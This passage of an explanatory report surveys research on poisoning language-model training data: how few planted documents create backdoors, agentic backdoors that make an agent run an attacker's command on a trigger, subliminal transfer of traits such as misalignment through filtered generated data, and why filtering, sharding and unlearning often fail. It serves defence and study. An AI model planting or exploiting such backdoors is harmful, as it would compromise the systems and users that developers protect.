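About 0.13% of crawled pages could therefore carry a planted comment into the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent corpus. The estimate is on the high side because it assumes outsiders can post on every page with comments, although some sites require an account or review comments first. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

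### Why more clean text may not help

They chose 250 because of an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all of the largest, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. The other half were smaller models trained on half or twice that ratio. Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus, designed to create a backdoor so that the model would write normally until it saw a certain trigger phrase and then produce gibberish.

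They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and almost not at all on their share of the corpus.

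Souly and colleagues found similar results in further tests. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after pretraining, they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

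More clean text would make an attack harder if the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the corpus. Poisoning 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment, and a corpus ten times as large would take ten times as many. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents, 250 are enough for either corpus, and the larger one probably gives the attacker more places to plant them.

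SpamBayes shows on a small scale how this can happen. Suppose a made-up word appears only in ten attack messages, which the filter has learned as spam. By the formulas given earlier, the word's score is 10.5/11, or 0.95, whether the filter has learned from a thousand other messages or a billion. Clean mail doesn't affect the score because it doesn't contain the word. A trigger phrase that is absent from ordinary text may work similarly, although a language model is far more complicated. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

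The break-even contamination fraction calculated earlier was based on a different kind of harm, a rise in average error. The backdoor hardly changes average error because it barely affects the model's answers when the trigger is absent.

The developer's task in removing poison changes too. Suppose an attack fails once no more than 100 poisoned documents remain, as in the gibberish experiment:

| Documents planted | Share of them the developer must remove |
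|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

Discarding text at random can work in principle, because the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. Dropping half of the corpus also drops about half of the poisoned documents. But a developer facing 1,000 of them would have to discard 90% of the corpus to get down to about 100.

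Levine and Feizi's voting method does give a guarantee against a fixed number of insertions, but here it would require each model to be very small. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models. If they split 260 billion tokens evenly, each gets about 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A single model trained on the whole corpus could be 500 times larger.

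However, when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They also left open whether behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish or switching languages require more poisoned documents.

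### More complicated behaviour and larger models

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, though the amount of clean data in its experiments varied only fourfold. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, testing a backdoor meant to make an AI agent use one of its software tools in a hidden way when a trigger appeared. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were 49% of the training set, and it became common from about 1,000. Clean examples also helped the attacker keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the agent also showed the behaviour without the trigger.

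In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive all the later stages of building an agent. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned only the pretraining text, and then put the models through several stages of clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared.

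When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. A prompt counted if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the less effective trigger, using a single run at each level. The rate fell from 20% with 0.1% poison to 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents.

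Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training. The experiment doesn't establish how many documents such an attack needs. The rate was 0.8% with 20 times as many documents as in the smallest case. Hu and colleagues attribute this result to chance variation between single runs.

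*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result doesn't prove that the same number of documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data, because the experiment only taught much smaller models to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a harmful action can survive post-training, but their command was a fixed piece of text and their largest model was smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest.

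The studies also differ on whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same poison, so the difference came from the models. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which they had planted comments favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias it had learned, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

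Graf and colleagues held the poisoned share of the corpus constant as the corpus grew, so larger models trained on more poisoned text. These models still kept less of the bias. This may be because the poison had no trigger. A preference for one company can affect any answer on the subject, so ordinary instruction training has more chance to change it, whereas clean examples never contain the trigger that activates a backdoor. Neither study tested this explanation, and they measured success quite differently.

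### Discarding a domain, a date range or changed files

How much a developer can safely discard depends on how the poison got in. If an attacker bought an expired domain, removing everything from that domain loses almost no useful data, because the new owner isn't serving the content that the maintainers indexed. In the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, expired domains accounted for between 0.09% and 6.48% of the images. A developer can check whether each domain last changed hands after the dataset was indexed. Carlini and colleagues used this check to search for past attacks, and also required that the images had changed. Among the larger domains in one dataset, they found one match, which was serving advertisements.

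Planted comments are harder to isolate, because an attacker can spread them over thousands of otherwise sound sites. Dropping every page with a comment section would remove 3.4% of the crawled pages. Removing only the comments would discard much less text, since the articles would stay, but it would still discard honest comments along with the poisoned ones and miss any comments that the software failed to recognise.

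Discarding Wikipedia would remove very few documents from a large English corpus, but it could leave smaller languages with too little text to train on. According to Carlini and colleagues, the multilingual version of BERT, an earlier language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia. More than 60% of the other language editions they examined were also easier to poison than the English one, so some of the languages in which Wikipedia is easiest to poison would have the least text left without it.

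A date range works better for Wikipedia than for most sources, because the site keeps a record of every edit. A developer who suspects one snapshot can switch to an earlier one and lose only a few weeks of changes. Carlini and colleagues also suggest holding each new snapshot for a day, then applying any reversals that trusted moderators made that day. By their figures, extending the review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors reverse from 50% to 90%. Applying the reversals removes malicious edits and keeps the articles, but it misses subtle changes that no human reader objects to.

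For the web in general, discarding a date range means dropping whole crawls, including everything that was new in them. Crawl dates also show only when pages were collected, so if someone planted the text two years before the latest crawl, removing that crawl leaves older copies in the corpus.

A hash check identifies changed files much more precisely, if somebody recorded the hashes before the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of the datasets they studied, who adopted it for six datasets. The check stops an attacker from replacing indexed images, but it also rejects every image that a site has resized, cropped or saved in another format.

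To see how many images this check would exclude, they used a collection of 3.3 million images that they had in its original form from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but 62% of those no longer matched their original hashes. A separate search of the same collection had found no attack, so nearly all of these changes were probably harmless. A developer who downloaded the collection in 2023 and enforced the check would have had 1.1 million images, a third of the original collection.

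A looser comparison, which accepts images that look nearly the same, would keep more of them. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

These figures are for images. An exact check on whole web pages might reject even more, because menus, advertisements and dates change constantly. A general crawl also has no trusted original to compare with.

Hashes are more useful when a developer worries that someone has altered a finished dataset on the service that hosts it. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For public datasets, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. A developer who downloaded a public dataset before the intrusion can compare that copy's hash with the current version's rather than rely on the company's search.

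### What removal costs in pretraining

The rough rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies that a corpus of 260 billion tokens supports a model with 13 billion parameters. Losing 3.4% of the text would reduce that to about 12.6 billion, and losing 62%, as in the hash check on images, would reduce it to 4.9 billion. These estimates assume that all text is equally valuable and that the developer has no more in reserve. The 3.4% loss may hardly matter to a developer with text to spare, unless the discarded part contains most of what the corpus has on some subject or in some language.

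Developers already discard most of what they crawl because of its low quality. In Graf and colleagues' test, quality filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with planted comments that had survived text extraction, and 92.8% of comparable pages with their original comments. The small difference suggests that the filters rejected pages because of their other text and that the poison had little effect. Such filtering reduces the number of poisoned documents, which helps if an attack needs a fixed number of them, but the attacker can compensate by posting on about 18 times as many pages.

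Hu and colleagues found that their attack worked better when the poisoned documents were written as ordinary prose than when they imitated conversations with an AI agent. Ordinary prose gives a filter for poison less to look for, and if 10,000 documents were planted, the filter would have to catch 99% of them. Lowering the filter's threshold to catch more poison would also remove more honest text. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning by Birhane and colleagues that filters applied without careful attention to context are likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

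The developer can't easily tell whether the removal worked, either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Such tests can measure how much ability a model loses when the developer discards data, but they are almost useless for checking whether a backdoor remains.

Researchers also remove text from a corpus for other reasons, and they disagree about whether removing it improves the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but if it never learned about a topic, they also have to teach it the missing knowledge.

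*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues the opposite for toxic language. Models pretrained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they were also better at detecting it, and their internal representations of it were easier to separate from those of other things. This made the toxicity easier to reduce in post-training, though too much toxic text could make the model harder to steer again. The paper concludes that developers should test whether removing bad data improves a model instead of assuming that it does.

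Neither paper studied an attacker who had planted text in the corpus, and their results don't easily apply to that case. A topic filter catches poison only if the poison is about that topic. Keeping toxic text can help because developers know what toxicity looks like and can train the model to avoid it. With a backdoor, developers usually know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so they don't know what to correct.

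A developer who doesn't want to discard suspect pages can have another language model rewrite them and train on the new versions, provided that the rewriting model is not compromised. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived.

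## Data generated by a compromised model

If the model that rewrites suspect pages has been poisoned, everything it writes is suspect too. The same is true of the answers, worked solutions and code that developers generate with one model to train another. Suppose a developer has collected a million such answers and learns, before training on them, that the model that wrote them had a backdoor or some other unwanted trait.

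Generated data is usually cheaper to replace than web text, because another model can answer the same questions for the price of the computing. That doesn't help if the compromised model was better than any other the developer can use. The developer may then want to remove every answer that shows the unwanted trait and keep the rest. In experiments since 2025, this has sometimes failed even when the remaining data had no visible connection to the trait.

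### A preference hidden in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues reported the original experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). It works as follows:

1. A language model, the teacher, gets a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes each question) telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of arbitrary numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
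4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Traits also passed to students through code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In another test, the teacher was fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved badly on many subjects. Training on its number sequences made the student misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

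Training on number sequences might change a model's favourite animal by itself, so the experiment needs a control student, trained on sequences from the same model without the prompt. With this control and 10,000 sequences per teacher, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was uneven, and students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. It was stronger with politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a teacher prompted to favour him did so in about 78%.

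A filter can detect almost nothing in such data. Given one sequence from a teacher with a preference and one from the control, a simple classifier would correctly identify the teacher with the preference about 53% of the time. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the number sequences carried more of the preference when the numbers were shortened from three digits to two and then to one, although they had expected the opposite.

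*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that traits more complex than a favourite animal can also transfer, including a letter-counting skill, a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a test environment for agents, though the results were sensitive to the precise set-up. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the backdoor test in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and the students learned this from 90,740 number sequences. But the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain far more information than the finished text a developer would normally have.

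### Why a shared starting model matters

The effect also occurs in a small network that doesn't process language. Feng and colleagues repeated a test by Cloud and colleagues in which a network has ten outputs for the ten MNIST digits and three spare outputs that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten. A student with the same initial parameters then learns only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student can then classify digits, although it was trained without digit images or labels.

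A short calculation gives the reason. Let the teacher and the student start from the same parameters, and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each parameter. One small step of training to close this gap moves the student's parameters by a multiple of

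JᵀJd

The part of this step that runs along d is proportional to

d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whether the inputs are questions about owls, lists of numbers or noise. If the teacher got its trait from a training step that reduced some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

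This covers one small step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become. It also assumes that the trait comes from a change in the teacher's parameters, which a system prompt doesn't change. For traits induced by a system prompt, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector.

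The argument no longer holds if the student starts from a different model. The gap between the two models' outputs then includes every other difference between them, and their parameters affect their outputs differently. The expression is no longer a square, so imitation is not guaranteed to move the student towards the trait.

Experiments with number sequences support this. Cloud and colleagues found almost no effect when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues later trained two students on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student based on Llama, a different model family, named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

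A developer whose student has a different starting model from the teacher's therefore has a much better case for keeping filtered data of this restricted kind. A few percent may still be too much if the trait is sabotaging programs rather than mentioning cats. The developer also has to know that the starting models differ, since two models with different names may both be fine-tuned versions of a third. Provenance records for generated data should therefore list the model that wrote the data and that model's starting model. If the teacher and student share a starting model that already had the trait, discarding the teacher's output won't remove it from the student.

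### Failures to transfer, and how far to trust them

Several attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral, even when the teacher and student came from the same model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found none in Llama 3.1, and none in any model when they fine-tuned all the parameters. They attributed the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks.

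Feng and colleagues dispute this. Low ranks need a higher learning rate (larger training steps). When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, and a student with a rank-1 correction named them 87% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

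Negative results are hard to rely on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that preferences for rabbits and frogs did not transfer, and linked this to the fact that the corresponding vectors failed to bring out those preferences directly. Feng and colleagues got both preferences to transfer strongly by tuning the learning rate of a rank-1 correction. If a developer trains one student on the suspect data with limited compute and sees nothing unusual, they still know little about what would happen with a different method or fifty times as much data.

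The result also complicates the advice to limit the influence of suspect data, because regularisation, one way to do this, made the transfer stronger. At 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference until Feng and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the correction. They suggest that the preference is a simple change to the model, so a learner pushed towards simple solutions is more likely to find it. They tested mostly simple preferences, and a more complicated trait may transfer only to a less restricted learner.

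### Rewriting and filtering ordinary text

Most generated training data is prose, which gives a model many more ways to express a preference. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a compromised model can safely rewrite text that someone else wrote. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano prompted to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. One language model checked every paraphrase for faithfulness, and a second rechecked samples. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

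This student named dolphins 19 points and eagles 11 points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from an unprompted teacher. The rise was only two or three points for wolves and elephants, and for owls it could have been chance. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the student of the dolphin-loving teacher still named dolphins 18 points more often. Accurate content therefore doesn't prove that a paraphrase is safe for a student built on the same model.

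Rewriting by a clean model ought to work better, since it replaces the compromised model's wording. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried this on short answers to ordinary instructions, written by a Gemma model with a prompt to favour a certain person, country or religion. They had already removed answers with any detectable reference to the target. The student was GPT-4.1, from a different family. The table shows how often it named the target when asked for its favourite:

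| Target | After removing 10% of answers at random | After filtering by a model that knew the target and the method | After a different model rewrote every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Students trained on clean data almost never named these targets. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points could be due to chance. Rewriting lowered all four rates, but it came close to removing the preference only for Stalin. With a smaller student, GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% but didn't reduce the rate for the United Kingdom.

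These results seem to contradict the need for a shared starting model. The most likely explanation is that prose contains faint hints that any model can pick up. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers in the Catholicism data. A different filtering model rejected about half of a sample of those answers, compared with 2% of the others. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with that model, students named Catholicism about half as often, though the experiment was run only once per setting. A commenter on *subliminal learning across models*, an earlier blog post on this work, would call this effect "subtle generalization" and reserve "subliminal" for traits that don't cross between models.

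Hints in the meaning of the text can affect any student model, but better filters and rewriting weaken them. Patterns specific to one model get past filters that look at content, so the safer response to them is to discard the data or train a student with a different starting model. A developer who plans to train a relative of the compromised model on its prose faces both problems, and no method tested so far makes such data safe.

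Researchers have found one way to remove the model-specific patterns. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the trait passes to the student through the few tokens where the prompted teacher's predictions differ from the student's. Leaving those tokens out of training removed the effect. But to identify those tokens, the developer needs a clean model to compare with the compromised teacher, and anyone who has a clean copy of the teacher can generate the data again.

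Part of the data may be safer than the rest. In one of Draganov and colleagues' tests, a student trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended instructions, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism more than half of the time, compared with less than a fifth of the time for a student trained on as many answers to moderately open-ended instructions. Keeping only the answers to closed questions would therefore reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because such answers strengthened the effect when added to the open-ended ones.

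Mixing in clean data also helps here, unlike with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining text. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 suspect answers in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. If only the share of suspect answers matters, adding clean examples weakens the trait, but discarding examples at random from the whole mixture doesn't help.

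### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

All these methods are meant to remove the trait from the data. Inoculation prompting instead leaves the flawed examples unchanged and adds an instruction to produce the flaw. For example, if the examples contain insecure code, the developer trains the model on them with a system prompt instructing it to behave maliciously, then removes that prompt at deployment. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt.

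*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), one of two papers from that year with the same main title, describes a small test with 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. In one version, the training answers were both playful and brief, and the aim was to teach playfulness without brevity. Ordinary training taught both. When the training prompts asked for brief answers, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training, but its answers got hardly any shorter.

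The paper predicts the result from how strongly the instruction brings out the trait before training. Suppose brevity is scored from 0 to 100, the training answers score 80, and the untrained model scores 20. Ordinary training has to raise the score by 60 points. If an instruction to be brief already raises the score to 75, training under that instruction has to add only five points, and perhaps only some of those carry over to ordinary prompts. If the instruction raises the score to 95, training lowers it and can leave the model less brief than at the start. The paper reports cases of this.

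The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, examined models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model misaligned far beyond programming. The models were trained under a prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards they showed no such misalignment when the system prompt was absent or asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But a prompt saying "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and prompts that mentioned writing code also did so to some degree, even "You write secure code." A company that deployed such a model as a programming assistant might use nearly those words.

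The developer has to know what is wrong with the data to write the instruction. In the owl experiment, the ideal instruction would be the teacher's own prompt. Given that prompt, the student would already predict the number sequences about as well as the teacher, because they are the same model, and training would add almost nothing. But a developer who sees only numbers has no reason to mention owls. An unknown backdoor poses the same problem, and a vague instruction to misbehave may not trigger it.

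Nief and colleagues' results suggest a cruder method that doesn't require this knowledge. They trained a Qwen student on data from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default one. A developer could train on suspect data under one prompt and deploy the model under another. However, any useful skill learned from the data might also depend on the training prompt, and anyone who typed that prompt could bring back a trait the developer had never identified.

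## A model already trained on compromised data

An operator may discover that data are compromised only after training a model on them. Deleting the data protects future models but doesn't fix this one, because the bad examples have already shaped its parameters. The operator can retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data, retrain only the parts that the bad examples affected, or try unlearning, which modifies the model to behave as if it had never been trained on those examples.

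Retraining from scratch removes all influence of the data the operator has deleted, but it takes about as much computation as the original training. The operator cannot run the training backwards instead. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that each update to a model depends on all the earlier ones, so a single example indirectly affects everything the model learns after it. An operator can return to an earlier state of the model only if someone saved it.

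### Retraining one model in twenty

Bourtoule and colleagues propose SISA, a system that reduces the computation needed for retraining. It splits the training data at random into parts called shards. As in Levine and Feizi's defence, it trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' predictions by vote, so a bad example affects only one model. With 20 shards, an operator who finds one bad example retrains one model, on 5% of the data.

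The saving shrinks quickly as the number of bad examples grows. A given shard has a 95% chance of not containing one randomly placed example, and its chance of containing none of 30 is

0.95^30 = 21.5%

On average, then, 78.5% of the shards, or 15.7 of the 20, contain at least one. In general, K examples scattered at random over S shards touch an average of

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

of them:

| Bad examples | Models to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the full retraining cost |
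|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 79% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues were thinking of privacy law and expected people to request the erasure of perhaps one record in a million. At that rate, their method does reduce the computation needed for retraining. A poisoning attack on a set of 50,000 images may involve 500 of them, which would affect every shard.

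If an operator puts each supplier's data in a separate shard, a breach at one supplier would require retraining only one model, and until then the poisoned data would have affected only one vote. But each model would learn from a narrower range of data. Bourtoule and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which people who are likely to request deletion share a shard, and warn that it may make the system's predictions less fair.

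Sharding also reduces accuracy, as it did for Levine and Feizi. On two simple tasks, classifying shopping records and reading house numbers in photographs, a system with 20 shards lost less than two percentage points. With more than 20 shards, the loss on simple tasks exceeded five points. ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, was much harder. The share of photographs for which the right answer was among the system's top five guesses fell by about 19 points, and processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining.

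Most of that loss disappears if all the models start from one that has already learned from other data. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from an ImageNet model and trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, splitting the data into ten shards lowered accuracy by about four points. But every shard's model then depends on the starting model, so if the starting model is compromised, retraining a shard doesn't help.

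### Poison the operator hasn't found

Bourtoule and colleagues did not study poisoning because their guarantee is stricter than a defence against poisoning requires. They guarantee that the system forgets the examples the operator deletes, but after an attack the operator may not know which ones to delete.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the operator has found only some of the manipulated examples. They used two kinds of manipulation:

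- In the backdoor attack, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of some images and gave all of these images the same wrong label. The altered images made up 1% of the training set, or 500 images in CIFAR-10.
- In the label attack, they swapped half of the labels between two similar classes. These were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, which came to 10% of the training set, and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100.

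They then gave each method between 10% and 100% of the manipulated examples, chosen at random, and measured accuracy on the inputs that the attack affects.

Retraining from scratch without the identified examples worked best when the operator had found them all. Against the label attack, it worked steadily better as the operator found more of the wrong labels, but against the backdoor it made no difference until the operator had found at least 80% of the altered images. Goel and colleagues report that removing 80%, which left 100 altered images among 49,600, was still not enough to get rid of the backdoor. Language models may present the same difficulty, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

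The other methods start from the trained model and change it:

| Method | How it works | Backdoor | Label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Trains all layers on the remaining data | Poor until most of the poison is known | Better than SCRUB |
| SCRUB | Pushes the model away from its old answers on the identified examples and holds it to them elsewhere | Somewhat better than further training | Poor |
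| Bad teacher | Makes the model's answers on the identified examples random | Poor | Poor |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Shrinks the parameters that matter most for the identified examples | Works with 10% of the poison known | No improvement |

Further training fails, as retraining does, because the remaining data still contain poison. SSD uses the remaining data only for comparison. It computes how strongly the loss on the identified examples depends on each parameter, relative to the loss on the remaining data. If that ratio exceeds a threshold, SSD divides the parameter by an amount that grows with the ratio. In the backdoored model, a few parameters had ratios as high as 800, and these presumably connected the white pixels with the wrong label. After the label attack, no ratio reached 200, so there was no small group of parameters to shrink.

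SSD also made the model less accurate on ordinary images, by about nine points in the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a version of SSD that is less sensitive to outliers, and reports that it reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

On medical scans with only two possible labels, SCRUB also removed the backdoor when little of the poison had been identified. With two labels, moving the model away from the wrong one moves it toward the right one. The same reasoning applies to a spam filter if its operator can be sure that the identified labels are wrong, but it doesn't apply to a dictionary mailing, where the labels are right.

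An operator rarely knows what share of the poisoned data they have found, but they can estimate it by carefully inspecting a random sample. If they inspect 5,000 out of 50,000 images and find 50 altered ones, there are probably about 500 altered images in the dataset, and the operator has found 10% of them. To find 80% this way, they would have to inspect 80% of the dataset. Random sampling also helps satisfy an assumption made by Goel and colleagues, that the identified examples are typical of the rest. Otherwise, an attacker who planted two backdoors might leave one easy to find, and unlearning based on that one may not affect the other.

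### When all the poison is known

If the operator has a complete list of the poisoned examples, retraining without them would work, so the only reason to use unlearning is to save computation. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods using the full list. They limited each method to 10% of the computation used for the original training, and also tried limits of 4%, 6% and 8%. One model was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The other was GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews.

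One attack aimed to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. These are the results with the full 10% of computing:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after 750 poisoned images | Accuracy after 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the remaining images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
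| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training updates for the poison | 10% | 10% |

For comparison, a model retrained without the poison scored 89.2%. Further training came within a few points of that, which could be good enough for an operator in a hurry. Three of the methods made the model worse than the attack had, and the last left it no better than random guessing among the ten classes.

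Further training worked much less well against narrower attacks. In one, the attacker altered 750 images so that the model would misclassify a particular picture. In another, GPT-2 learned to give the attacker's answer for reviews containing the word "Disney", which appeared in 355 training reviews. No method removed either attack completely, and success on one task didn't predict success on another. For instance, reversing the updates weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but didn't help GPT-2 to a similar degree.

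An operator who doesn't know the attacker's target can't check directly whether unlearning has worked. The usual substitute is a membership test, which classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Most of the eight methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive one. They added random noise to some training images and recorded it. If the model has forgotten these images, its response to small changes in the clean originals should correlate no more strongly with the recorded noise than with fresh noise. By this test, none of the methods had removed all traces of the images. In one example, on a scale where zero means complete forgetting, the trace shrank only from 0.35 to 0.23.

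Their results varied with the attack, as did those of *MUBox* (2025), which compared unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 after a label-flipping attack and after a backdoor attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when it had to unlearn 2,500 flipped labels but not 5,000.

### Why clean data may not undo the damage

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a small computing budget may not be enough to move it back. They may also move the model in a direction that training on clean data never corrects.

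A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives an input x the score w·x and learns by reducing the squared error. For an example with the correct score y, the gradient is

2(w·x − y)x

Each update therefore changes the weights w only along x, so training on clean inputs never changes the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. In a spam filter of this kind, further training on clean mail won't change the weight of a made-up word that only the attacker used. Retraining from a starting weight of zero would remove that weight, and a penalty on large weights would gradually remove it.

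The experiment on simple models supported this explanation, because the change needed to remove the poison was nearly perpendicular to the changes that clean data produced. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that a complete method has to use the poisoned examples themselves. Deleting every copy of the poison straight after a breach could therefore be a mistake. An operator who keeps an isolated copy can use it to unlearn the poison and to test whether the attack still works.

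### Language models and further training

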